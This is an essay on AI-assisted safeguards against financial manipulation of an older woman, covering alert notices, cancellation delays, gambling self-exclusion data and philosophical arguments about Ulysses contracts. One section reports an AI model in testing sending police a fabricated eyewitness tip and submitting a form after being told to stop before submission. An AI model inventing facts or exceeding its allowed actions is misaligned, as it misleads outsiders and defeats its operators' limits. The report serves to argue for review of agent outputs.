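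Ruth's document says that the assistant will tell her what it has noticed and then tell her niece, but it doesn't specify the time between the two. She could set it at fifteen minutes. The assistant would place the hold before it spoke to her, so the money would be safe in the meantime. Ruth could write an explanation for the assistant to send with the notice, but she could not stop the notice. Her friend could still help her write the explanation in fifteen minutes, but that is a smaller problem than an afternoon of coaching, and her niece could ask about it.

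Ruth's niece also needs more detail than OpenAI gives a trusted contact. If she hears only that someone may be manipulating Ruth, she will have to guess who, and she might accuse the wrong friend. Asking Ruth directly whether someone is manipulating her is also riskier than asking a person about suicide. OpenAI can reassure contacts that, according to research, asking people whether they are suicidal does not make them more so, but Ruth may feel insulted by her niece's question. A question about a particular payment or a missed call would be easier for both of them.

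### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The more detail an alert includes, the more an AI model can get wrong. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The model had seen nobody, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text and was not trying to deceive anyone.

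The model had instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. In a separate test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay that they called "unacceptable." Anthropic described this and other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged that they had minimal real-world impact.

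The incident doesn't show how often a purpose-built alert service would invent details, since Haiku wasn't running one. But like Haiku, Ruth's assistant would be sending an outsider information about someone who may have done nothing wrong. Her niece would be more likely than a police website to take it seriously, because Ruth has asked her to.

In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police reveals how digital agents can do as they're told and still cause trouble*, the law professor Anat Lior says companies should tell AI agents what they may do, not just what they may not do, and should check anything the agents send into the real world. Ruth's assistant could follow both rules. It could send only two kinds of message, one to her niece and one to Walter, using the numbers in her document. Ordinary software would copy the dates and amounts from her records, and a reviewer would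 compare the notice with those records before the assistant sent it. The assistant should also log every notice, so that somebody can find a mistake in days instead of months and send the recipient a correction.

### A notice for Ruth's niece

Suppose that Ruth sends $600 to a man from an online gardening forum, misses her third Sunday call in a row, and then asks her assistant to send him another $2,500. Two of her signs have now appeared within a month. The assistant could call her niece, read out this notice, and then send it as a text message:

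> *Ruth asked her AI assistant to tell you if two of the signs on her list appeared within a month. On May 4 she sent $600 to someone she does not seem to have met in person. She has also missed your last three Sunday calls.*
>
> *She now wants to send the same person $2,500. That payment is on hold until May 17, or until May 24 if neither you nor Walter has answered. After that it will go through if she still wants it to.*
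>
> *This does not prove that anything is wrong. Ruth knows about this message and adds: "He's a friend from my gardening forum, and the money is for his car."*
>
> *Please call or visit her, and ask about him before you give an opinion. Please do not contact him or tell her brother. If you doubt that this message is genuine, call her lawyer on the number Ruth gave you.*

The reviewer can check the payments and the missed calls against Ruth's records, but not whether she has met the man, so the notice is less definite about that. It leaves out his name and everything he wrote, because her document does not let the assistant show her messages to anyone. Her niece can ask Ruth who he is, and can see from the deadline how soon she needs to act. The hold also gives the niece an ordinary reason to call.

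The request not to tell Ruth's brother is included because a contact can pass a notice on to anyone. OpenAI encourages contacts to consider involving other people if they cannot reach the user, which is sensible when someone's life may be in danger. Ruth's niece has at least a week, so she has no such reason to involve Ruth's brother.

The lawyer's number is there because an unexpected message about a frozen payment looks very much like a scam. Walter's notice can be shorter:

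> *Ruth asked her AI assistant to let you know when she might need a visit. Could you knock on her door today or tomorrow?*

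## Cancelling the arrangement: notice, delay and locks

Suppose Ruth could cancel the whole arrangement immediately. Her assistant tells her that it has put the $2,500 on hold and will contact her niece in fifteen minutes, and she forwards this message to her friend from the gardening forum. If he is a fraud, he tells her to cancel. She does, the payment goes out, and neither her niece nor Walter is told. The arrangement fails even though her warning signs were well chosen and the assistant noticed them in time.

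The cancellation rule therefore decides whether the arrangement binds Ruth at all. The table lists five possible rules, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Ruth can cancel | Existing example | What a manipulator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A US psychiatric directive, while its author has decision-making capacity | Persuade Ruth once |
| At once, with notice to her contact | Trusted Contact in ChatGPT | Persuade Ruth, and prepare her for a call from her niece |
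| After a delay | The gambling blocks that UK banks offer | Keep Ruth persuaded for several days |
| Only if someone else agrees | A Dutch self-binding directive | Persuade or deceive that person as well |
| Not before a fixed date | The UK's register for people who want to stop gambling online | Wait, or help Ruth get around the arrangement |

### Telling the contact

ChatGPT users can remove their trusted contact in the settings at any time, with no waiting period. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, users confirm the removal, and the contact then gets a brief message about it. To correct a contact's phone number, users also have to remove the person and send a new invitation, and the feature stays off until the person accepts. A contact who gets the message therefore cannot tell whether the user is in trouble, has chosen someone else or is correcting a phone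 number.

Leaving takes longer for the contact than for the user. A contact who has accepted the role has to write to OpenAI's support staff, and removal may take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. The user learns only that the contact is unable to serve.

Notifying Ruth's niece of a cancellation is little trouble for Ruth and prevents a manipulator from ending the monitoring in secret. The niece could call the same day. But the money could still be transferred before she called, and she might assume Ruth was just tired of the assistant. They should agree beforehand that a cancellation is a reason to call.

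### Who may revoke a psychiatric directive

Whether someone can revoke a psychiatric directive usually depends on whether they have decision-making capacity when they try. Bielby's *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* describes the law as it stood in 2012. In the United States, people with capacity could always revoke a directive. Arizona and Washington let people decide in advance whether they could also revoke it without capacity. In England, a judge had ruled in 2003 that any condition making an advance directive irrevocable was void. The Dutch rule is stricter, since a person who wants to revoke must repeat the signing procedure, which includes getting the independent expert's certificate again.

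A rule based on capacity can bind P, the patient with bipolar disorder, because he may lose capacity during a manic episode. It would not bind Ruth, who would probably keep hers. These laws concern medical treatment and not AI assistants, but courts might be just as reluctant to hold a capable adult to monitoring that she wants to end. (Whether it would be right to hold her to it is a separate question.)

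Bielby suggests that the law could distinguish a directive that nobody can revoke from one that makes revoking harder but still possible. Notice and a short delay would both be permitted, since they only make revoking harder. Bielby also proposes that patients share some of their legal capacity with a trusted person, who would help them make the arrangement and carry it out. If Ruth needed that person's agreement to cancel, a manipulator would have to persuade them both, though he might also try to become the trusted person himself.

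### Locks on gambling

Gambling registers provide some of the best evidence on strong cancellation rules, because so many people use them. When UK residents sign up to Gamstop, it blocks them from all licensed gambling websites. They choose a minimum term of six months, one year or five years. According to Gamstop's *History*, they cannot remove the block during that time. In July, 614,738 people were on the register, and more than half had chosen five years (Gamstop, 2026).

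The lock also affects how Gamstop may use people's data. In the 2022 version of its *Privacy Policy*, Gamstop says it does not rely on consent to run the block, because people may withdraw consent. It relies mainly on its contract with them. An AI company that offered locked monitoring in Britain would face the same problem with private messages, which are much more sensitive than the names and addresses Gamstop needs.

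UK banks offer a milder block on gambling payments. Customers can usually switch it off in an app, but at most banks the payments stay blocked for another 48 or 72 hours. That may be long enough for an urge to gamble to pass, but a manipulator can easily keep up the pressure on Ruth for three days.

*Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes the rules for leaving Australia's register. Nobody can leave in the first three months, except people who have registered before. After that, someone who wants to leave early must discuss the decision with a counselor, psychologist or doctor, who cannot veto it, and sign a formal declaration that the discussion took place. BetStop then notifies any support persons the user has named. Seven days later it removes the user, unless they have changed their mind.

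*BetStop* (2026), by the Australian regulator ACMA, shows that 54,859 people had registered by the end of 2025 and 35,135 were still excluded. About 2% of users have canceled early, which is more than the register's operator had expected. People who chose longer terms were more likely to cancel.

Users with a support person were less likely to cancel early, and 70% of them had excluded themselves for life, compared with 56% of the others. This does not prove that the notices work, because people willing to tell a relative about their gambling may be more determined to stop. Only about one user in ten had named a support person. Among those who knew they could but chose not to, 45% considered gambling a private matter and 30% were embarrassed to ask. Ruth will probably find it easier to ask her niece now, while she has nothing to be embarrassed about.

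Campaigners against gambling harm told Eccles that canceling had become too easy, especially since people could make the declaration online. He recommended that BetStop consider asking for better evidence of the conversation. He also wanted the three-month lock to apply to people who had registered before, because some were repeatedly joining and leaving. Some gambling companies wanted lifetime exclusion to be the only option, but that could discourage people from registering. An AI company that offered only a strict lock might lose users like Ruth in the same way.

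### How many people evade or regret the lock?

Evasion may be common. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a survey of 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had excluded themselves through Spelpaus, the national register, 65 (49%) said they had gambled during the exclusion. A similar survey in 2020 found 38%, but it covered only more frequent online gamblers.

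The British figure is much lower. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports that about 8% of Gamstop users in an independent evaluation had bet with unlicensed operators. But the Swedish survey counted every kind of gambling, including lottery tickets and private bets that Spelpaus does not block, and the British figure leaves these out.

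According to Gamstop, 80% of users in the same evaluation said they would recommend the service and 78% said it delivered the results they had hoped for. These answers do not show how many people wanted to end their exclusion early. A case study from the UK's Gambling Commission describes Harriet, a 50-year-old whose daughter had helped her register. With two months left, she wanted to play slot machines immediately and did not care who ran them, so she searched for websites that she could use while on Gamstop. Some unlicensed sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract people in her position. Ruth would not have to search for a way out as Harriet did, because a manipulator would find one for her.

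### Locked savings in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a lock on savings in a randomized experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 of the bank's current and former clients, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings amount they had set. A control group received no offer, and a third group received a visit encouraging them to save in the usual accounts.

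Of the 710 clients offered a locked account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all those offered an account than in the control group. The difference was only about $8 per person and was statistically weak. The average advantage over the group that received only encouragement could have been due to chance, though people offered an account were more likely to have increased their savings by at least a fifth.

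Half of the locked accounts never held more than the opening deposit. By the end of the year, 110 accounts with a target date had reached it, and the owners of 109 chose to leave the money in. The bank also allowed early withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client provided documents. In the first six months, nobody used these exceptions. This suggests that a lock can allow a few exceptions without becoming useless, although Ashraf and colleagues could not say whether the accounts left people better off overall.

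A later experiment with 913 people in the Philippines was less encouraging. Clients who took up the offer chose their own savings plan and a penalty for abandoning it. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports that savings rose a lot on average, but 55% of these clients defaulted and lost money. They may have chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. In a World Bank blog post, John, writing as Hofmann, also cited an experiment in which 66% of smokers who staked savings on quitting failed and lost the money.

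People can therefore misjudge how strong a lock they need, even against a weakness they know well. Ruth is more likely to misjudge it, since she has never met the person she wants protection from. Her lock would also have to withstand someone deliberately working against it, whereas savers and gamblers are defending themselves mainly against their own impulses.

### What a seven-day delay is worth

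A delay helps people who are being manipulated but inconveniences everyone else who cancels. A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows when a delay is worthwhile.

Suppose 10% of people who cancel are being manipulated, each of them stands to lose $50,000, and a seven-day delay prevents half of those losses. The delay then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $2,500 per cancellation. The other 90% cancel for their own reasons and must also wait seven days. The savings exceed the cost of their waiting if it costs each of them less than $2,500 / (0.90 × 7), or about $397 a day.

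More generally, let *p* be the share of cancellations made under manipulation, *L* the loss at stake, *q* the share of losses that the delay prevents, and *d* its length in days. The delay is worthwhile if its daily cost to each user who isn't being manipulated is less than *pqL* / ((1 − *p*)*d*). This threshold depends heavily on *p*.

| Share of cancellations made under manipulation | Value of the delay per cancellation | Highest daily cost at which it pays |
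|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $25 | $4 |
| 1% | $250 | $36 |
| 5% | $1,250 | $188 |
| 10% | $2,500 | $397 |
| 25% | $6,250 | $1,190 |

Many people would accept another week of monitoring for $36 a day, but fewer would for $4. Nobody knows what share of cancellations come from people who are being manipulated. It is probably higher than the share of all users who are being manipulated, because a manipulator has a reason to make people cancel. If 0.2% of users were being manipulated, and they were 20 times as likely to cancel as anyone else, they would account for about 4% of cancellations. The delay would then be worthwhile if people would accept the extra monitoring for up to about $143 a day.

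The assumption that the delay prevents half of the losses may be too generous. If Ruth's friend learns that canceling takes a week, he can have her cancel today and ask for the money in eight days. The delay then helps only if someone changes Ruth's mind during that week, so her niece has to know that she has canceled. If the delay prevented 5% of losses instead of half, the limit in the 10% case would fall from $397 a day to about $40.

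### Ways out that no lock closes

Even if Ruth could not cancel for five years, she could stop using the assistant. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature applies to a single account, so a user could leave the contact in place and have the revealing conversations in another account. Ruth could also use another company's assistant, move her money to another bank, or talk to her friend on a phone her assistant cannot monitor.

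Gambling registers have similar gaps. Eccles heard about users who opened betting accounts in a parent's or spouse's name, or asked a friend to bet for them. One man lost more than $70,000 after registering to gamble with a different first name, email address and phone number. BetStop can improve its name matching but cannot stop a friend from placing a bet.

These ways out still take some effort, and a manipulator has to persuade Ruth to use them. She might become suspicious if a friend asked her to buy a second phone. Her assistant could also tell her niece if Ruth stopped using it for two weeks, although Ruth might only be on vacation.

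A stricter cancellation rule could make evasion more likely. If the monitoring annoys Ruth and she can end it in a week, she will probably wait, but a one-year lock would give her a good reason to open another account that her assistant can't see. A moderate rule that she accepts may therefore protect her better than a strict one.

### Renewal and slow manipulation

Ruth's document expires after a year unless she renews it, so an arrangement she has forgotten or outgrown won't last into her old age. But expiry also makes the arrangement easier for a manipulator to end, because he can keep her busy until the date passes instead of persuading her to cancel.

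BetStop ends an exclusion when its term is over, but warns the user and any support persons beforehand. Gamstop keeps the block in place for up to seven more years after the term ends unless the person phones to remove it (Gamstop, *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*). Since the end of 2024, people who choose a five-year term have also had the option of automatic renewal. More than half were using it by the end of 2025, according to SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling* (2026), so many people who want a lock apparently do not want to have to decide about it again.

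Automatic renewal would suit Ruth less well than it would suit a gambler. A gambler can be fairly sure that online casinos will still be a danger in five years, but Ruth's life and friendships may change in ways that make her list of signs useless. She could let the document expire, as long as the assistant warns her niece and her lawyer a month ahead, so that letting it lapse is no more secret than canceling it.

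These safeguards do little against someone willing to take two years. By the first review, Ruth may have known her friend for eleven months and believe he is the kindest person she has ever met. She may gladly renew the document but ask to exempt payments to him because he has caused two false alarms. A year later, she may want him to replace Walter. Each change would look reasonable next to the previous version, so her lawyer should keep the first version and compare every new one with it. If most of the changes benefit the same person, the lawyer should ask Ruth about that person in private.

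### When the contact becomes hostile

Rules that make canceling harder depend on the contact still meaning well. Suppose a woman named her husband as her contact before he became violent, and she is now preparing to leave him. A cancellation notice may warn him that she is about to go. BetStop and ChatGPT both notify contacts when a user removes them. He would also keep receiving alerts for another week under a seven-day delay, or until the term ended under a lock.

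Average costs can hide cases like hers. In the calculation that assumes 10% of cancellations are made under manipulation, the delay is worthwhile if it costs honest users less than about $2,778 each, on average, over the week. If one honest user in a hundred suffered harm equivalent to $300,000 because a violent contact had been warned, that would add $3,000 to the average, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

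Ruth can avoid most of this danger if the arrangement lets her drop a contact without canceling everything else. She should be able to do this immediately, without giving a reason and without the assistant telling that person, but replacing a contact should still take as long as canceling. A manipulator could exploit this by persuading her to drop her niece, so the assistant should tell Walter and her lawyer if she does. The assistant should treat dropping both contacts as canceling, because only the lawyer would be left to hear about a warning.

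Her document could put it this way:

> *8. I can cancel this document at any time by telling my assistant. It will tell my niece and my lawyer the same day, and the document will end seven days later unless I change my mind. My lawyer will offer to talk to me alone during that week but cannot stop me from canceling. A payment that is already on hold will stay on hold until its original date, and my assistant will still send any notice that is already due.*
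>
> *9. I can drop a contact at once. My assistant will tell my other contact and my lawyer, but it will not tell the person I have dropped, even if I cancel later. Adding a new contact takes seven days, and my lawyer must talk to me alone first.*

The rule about payments is necessary because a hold can last ten business days, longer than the seven-day delay. Without that rule, Ruth could free the $2,500 early by canceling. The conversation with the lawyer resembles BetStop's requirement to see a counselor, except that Ruth may decline it. Giving the lawyer a veto would protect her more from her friend, but she would then need the lawyer's permission to stop being watched.

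## Whether the earlier self has authority over the later one

Ruth's document makes her wait a week to cancel, but after that nobody can refuse her. She could have written a stricter one, instructing her assistant to ignore any cancellation. Her niece would then have to explain why something Ruth signed last year should count for more than what Ruth says today.

*The Ulysses Contract* (Futility Closet, 2014) retells the case of J.S., a psychiatric patient described in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1982. J.S. had agreed in advance to take part in a study of an experimental medication but later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so J.S. left the study. When he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

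Several arguments support holding someone like J.S. to an earlier decision. Many people who make them call a patient "competent" rather than say the patient has decision-making capacity. Some reserve "competence" for a legal judgment and "capacity" for a clinical one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* says the distinction breaks down in practice.

### When the later self lacks capacity

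The least controversial argument relies on loss of capacity. Applied to P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, it goes like this:

1. A refusal is binding only if the person has the capacity to make it.
2. P had capacity when he asked for early admission, and he loses it during a manic episode.
3. When people cannot make a valid decision, others should follow the last valid one they made for that situation.
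4. Therefore, clinicians should admit P even if he objects.

One objection is that P, unlike an unconscious patient, still has wishes during an episode, and he hates being detained whether or not he could pass a capacity test. Gergel and Owen reply that he keeps all his human rights and clinicians must respect what he is going through, but that he cannot revoke his directive until his capacity returns.

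This reply assumes that a decision can remain in force after the person has stopped wanting it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, called this precedent autonomy. He began by asking why we let people make choices that seem bad for them. If the reason is that people usually know their own interests best, an old document carries little weight, because its author was guessing about a situation they had never been in. Dworkin thought there was a better reason, and he built his argument on it:

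1. We respect people's choices so that they can shape their whole lives according to their own values.
2. That includes the parts of their lives in which they can no longer do this for themselves.
3. Someone who has lost this ability cannot revise the choices they made while they had it.
4. Therefore, the earlier choices stand, even if the person now wants something else.

Dworkin tested this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man pleads for blood with a clear head, Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone were sure he would be appalled the next day. But if an accident has left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin would withhold it. He wants the blood just as much in both cases and would regret it just as much, but he can revoke his earlier refusal only when he is clear-headed.

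Dworkin's condition concerns whether a person can still see particular decisions as part of a life organized around their values. The ordinary capacity test instead concerns one decision at a time, so someone who can no longer run a business may still be able to decide whether to move into a nursing home. Dworkin suggested that a patient with dementia might fail his test if their choices contradicted one another, or "perhaps" if they broke radically with the patient's earlier values. He did not propose applying that last suggestion to healthy people, which would deny every sincere convert the right to decide for themselves. The rest of his argument gives Ruth's document no power over her while she is still in charge of her life.

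### Objections from dementia

Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect signs a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. Dworkin would follow the directive. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argued that others should sometimes disregard a patient's directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

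One of Dresser's reasons is that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being. She cites research showing this in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), and notes that many patients adapt to a life they would once have dreaded. Her other reason would apply even if the woman had predicted her condition perfectly. A decision made today can affect only the woman's present and future, so satisfying an interest she no longer has does her no good.

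Dworkin answered by distinguishing two sorts of interest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and they disappear when the feeling is no longer possible. Critical interests concern whether what we value comes about, whether or not we experience it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and others can look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought the woman likewise still has an interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading, though she can't understand that interest now.

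In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted that critical interests matter but denied that patients with dementia can no longer form them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too forgetful to plan a visit to her daughter, yet still believe that family matters. Jaworska argued that this ability to value things is enough to give the patient's present interests authority, and that other people can help with the planning. Her old directive would then apply only after she had lost the ability to value anything.

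In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) thinks both accounts wrongly give all the authority to either the past or the present. His example is Ms. Bell, who always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family but, since developing dementia, has enjoyed giving them to neighbors. In a later version of Jaworska's view, as long as a patient can care about something, her present outlook prevails. Ms. Bell's old wish would therefore not count while she still cared about her neighbors, but would count again once she could no longer care about anything.

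Franklin-Hall would instead ask whether Ms. Bell can answer for the change in this particular value. If she can still understand why the heirlooms mattered to her, she has changed her mind and the old wish no longer counts. If the disease has taken away that understanding, her old wish keeps some weight, but so does the pleasure she takes in her gifts. This seems the most plausible of the three positions, although her daughter would still find it difficult to judge how much weight to give each.

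### Which self is the real one

P and the people who know him consider him "himself" when he is well and a different person when he is manic. This suggests another argument for following his directive:

1. Respecting people means respecting the wishes that express their own values.
2. P's directive expresses his values, while the refusal he makes during an episode comes from his illness.
3. Therefore, clinicians respect P by following the directive.

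*Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* attributes a version of this argument to the philosophers van Willigenburg and Delaere. They hold that such contracts protect a patient's authenticity, meaning the deep concerns that make up the patient's identity. Without authenticity, they argue, nobody can govern their own life. Franklin-Hall gives a more cautious version in *Binding the Self* (2023). He argues that an earlier decision has authority only if it expresses the values the person still holds better than their present decision does. P's directive would then have authority because he still cares about his children and his home, not simply because he wrote it first.

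The difficulty is deciding which values are P's own. P writes the directive while well, and also decides while well that the well self is the real one. Not everyone with bipolar disorder would agree, since a few people in the British survey trusted their own thinking when unwell.

Gergel and Owen reply that clinicians can compare what P says now with the rest of his life. His beliefs during early mania may fit together but be unrecognizable compared with those he has held for decades. Someone who has always been changeable can still be consistent with his past. P also remembers his manic episodes, so he knows something of both states when he judges between them.

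This works for P partly because a diagnosis already explains the break with his past. A man with no diagnosis who joins a strict congregation at 50 could look just as unlike his earlier self, but that would not show that his faith was inauthentic. Other tests of authenticity do not favor the past. *Advance Directives*, a paper on dementia, adapts the philosopher John Christman's idea that a preference is authentic if the person does not feel alienated from it. By that standard, the woman who now enjoys her garden may authentically wish to go on living, whatever she wrote before.

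### Thanking the doctors afterwards

If nobody can say which self is real, perhaps clinicians could wait and ask the patient. Alan Stone, a Harvard psychiatrist who gave the lectures *Psychiatry and Morality* (1982), is known for the "thank you" theory, which justifies forced treatment by the patient's later gratitude. The name was already in use by 1979, when Bloom, Shore and Treleaven surveyed judges on the subject in *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute*. According to the editorial *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment*, nothing reassures a psychiatrist who has forced treatment on someone as much as a grateful patient.

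In P's case, the argument would be:

1. Clinicians may treat someone by force if that person will approve of it after recovering.
2. When P is well, he looks back on his past admissions and says that they came too late.
3. Therefore, clinicians may admit him early next time.

The thanks come after the treatment, so clinicians have to predict them. This is easier with P than with most patients because of his many past admissions and repeated requests. A deeper problem is that the treatment may itself produce the approval. Schelling raised this doubt about Captain Ahab, and it would apply to any treatment that changed what a patient valued. Dworkin's example of a Jehovah's Witness raises another problem. If we should give blood to a clear-headed man who will be horrified by it tomorrow, his view tomorrow cannot be the only thing that matters.

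Oliver Hallich's *Ulysses Revisited* (2024), which shares its title with Elster's chapter, addresses some of this by separating what clinicians are permitted to do from what turns out to be right. A Ulysses contract authorizes them to treat the patient and protects them from blame if they do. But whether the treatment was right depends on the patient's retrospective consent. If P were furious after he recovered, his clinicians would have been justified in treating him but would still have done the wrong thing. They might also be right to ignore the contract, if he later approved of their doing so. Hallich concludes that these contracts are not morally binding and that the law should not make them so.

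By this standard, J.S.'s plea for another chance suggests that the unit was wrong to let him go. But he was never held to the study against his will, and he might have felt differently if he had been. Hallich's view also gives clinicians little guidance at the time, since they are permitted to act but cannot know whether they should. It does correctly allow that someone who has promised to restrain a friend may have good reasons not to when the time comes, and that the contract alone can't rule those reasons out.

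### When the patient still has capacity

The hardest cases involve patients who refuse treatment while they still have the capacity to understand and weigh the decision. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) describes Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Her medication keeps her well, with few side effects, but from time to time she decides she has been well long enough to do without it. She gradually becomes distrustful and then paranoid, disappears, and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to an emergency room. After treatment she returns to work, and eventually the cycle repeats. Much of the harm may occur before she loses capacity.

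As long as Lucy has capacity, Gergel and Owen would let her revoke her directive at any time and would not let anyone override her. Their proposal changes the timing of capacity assessments and the evidence clinicians use in them. If she showed the warning signs in her directive and refused treatment, clinicians would have to assess her immediately, taking into account what she had written about those signs. If they found that she lacked capacity, they could treat her by force.

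The extra evidence matters because people with mania may reason fluently and still lack capacity. They tend to lose insight into their illness and the ability to apply information to themselves. P says that during an episode he thinks he is well and that everyone else has the diagnosis wrong. A doctor meeting him for the first time might see only a talkative man with travel plans, but would learn from the directive what such plans have led to before.

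Gergel and Owen criticize a Dutch directive that required no capacity assessment. It allowed six weeks of compulsory care for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs, including unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Many healthy people do these things. Ruth's list has the same weakness, which is tolerable only because her signs lead to a phone call and a short hold.

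Gergel and Owen's proposal may still come too late for P. The study that found impaired capacity in nearly all patients with mania tested them on admission, but P wants help before admission. During the first days of an episode he may have capacity by any fair test, and they would have to let him refuse.

Standing and Lawlor would intervene sooner. They call the period between good health and relapse "spiralling," when symptoms have returned but many patients still pass the capacity test. Their main argument can be put this way:

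1. Capacity comes in degrees, and Lucy has less of it when she is spiralling than when she wrote her contract.
2. The contract protects what matters most to her, and enforcing it restricts her only for a time.
3. Therefore, clinicians should follow the contract unless they have enough evidence that she has genuinely changed her mind.

Clinicians ordinarily respect the decision of a patient who passes the capacity test. Under this proposal, Lucy could pass and still be treated by force, either because clinicians compare her present capacity with her earlier capacity or because the contract raises the level she must reach. *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* points out that a varying standard would be hard to reconcile with the law in England and Wales, which has a single test and accepts that people with capacity may make unwise decisions.

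Standing and Lawlor think the single test can give absurd results. They imagine Ulysses at the mast, calmly explaining that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, that he understands the risk, and that he can think of no better death. He might well pass the test. To leave out the danger to his crew, they put him alone on a ship with an autopilot, where someone on shore controls the ropes by radio. They expect most people to agree that the controller should keep him tied up until he is out of earshot, after which he can always turn around and sail back.

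Standing and Lawlor defend enforcing Lucy's contract as soft paternalism, which permits interference only until it is clear that someone is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can shout a warning, a stranger may hold him back. Once he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, the stranger must let go. Similarly, once Lucy is stable, she may cancel her contract and refuse any future treatment. Standing and Lawlor also reject the excuse that leaving her alone merely allows harm. They argue that ignoring the contract would be a form of neglect, because she depends on her doctors and wrote it for this situation.

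A critic might say that Lucy can never successfully refuse, because her doctors can treat any refusal as a sign that she is spiralling. Standing and Lawlor answer with two versions of a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment, explains that he no longer wants the contract and cancels it. In the other, he first announces his change of mind after the police have arrested him and a psychiatrist is trying to treat him. They would accept the first change of mind and doubt the second. Drawing on Ryan Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), they look for evidence that a patient has rationally reconsidered the plan, since plans are meant to survive passing desires.

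This is a reasonable way to recognize impulsiveness but would be a poor one for manipulation. Ruth's friend could help her make an appointment with her lawyer and rehearse a thoughtful explanation of why she no longer needs to be watched. Standing and Lawlor also limit their contracts to people who have relapsed before and request a treatment that has already worked for them, and Ruth meets neither condition.

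Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses Is Competent to Refuse*, goes further by accepting that the patient may have all the capacity needed to refuse. His argument is about time:

1. Respecting autonomy means letting people shape their circumstances over time, as well as letting them have what they want now.
2. A patient with an episodic illness will live with the consequences of today's decision after the episode has ended.
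3. Therefore, clinicians can respect the patient's autonomy by enforcing the directive, even against a competent refusal.

The capacity test no longer settles the matter here. As Gergel and Owen read Davis, P's wishes when well should prevail because they dominate over the course of his life. This argument could justify too much, because everyone lives with the consequences of their decisions, and we do not usually force people to keep last year's resolutions. Dworkin's clear-headed Jehovah's Witness is an especially awkward case, since he too may regret his choice for years. Davis could reply that withholding the blood would kill the man, leaving him no future to shape, whereas P would be home within weeks and free to revoke his directive. That reply is fairly strong for P, but the whole justification then depends on his coming home.

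### Mania, dementia and a scam

Almost all these arguments assume that the episode will end and that the person will then be able to judge what others did. This is usually true of mania. P recovers, remembers what happened, and can say whether his clinicians acted too early, too late or too harshly. He can then change his directive before the next episode. Each recovery also gives his clinicians better evidence about what he will approve of.

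People do not recover from dementia, so the woman who enjoys her garden will never be able to say whether following her directive was right. That may be why Hallich does not equate Ulysses contracts with directives about dementia. Davis's reasoning seems to favor her present wishes, since she is the one who will live with any treatment from now on. Dworkin's argument can still support the directive, because it does not depend on her recovering. But it applies only if she has lost the ability to run her life by her own values, and Jaworska objects that many patients keep enough of that ability for their present values to count.

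Suppose the woman in Brooklyn who lost money on a fake investment platform had asked her brokerage in advance to delay such transfers. Nothing suggests that she lacked capacity, so neither the ordinary test nor Dworkin's argument would give that request authority over her later order. She may not need either one, because the fraudster changed her beliefs without changing her values, and she presumably still wanted to provide for her daughter.

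She is therefore like the man at the damaged bridge. Her brokerage could justify holding the transfer long enough to show her that the platform was fake, and once she understood this, she could say whether the delay had been right. If she still wanted to send the money, soft paternalism would require the brokerage to send it. This is a good argument for a hold like Ruth's, but not for a power to override her. The hold also has to come before the proof, because a victim who recognizes the fraud a month later may wish her brokerage had delayed the transfer but cannot easily recover the money.

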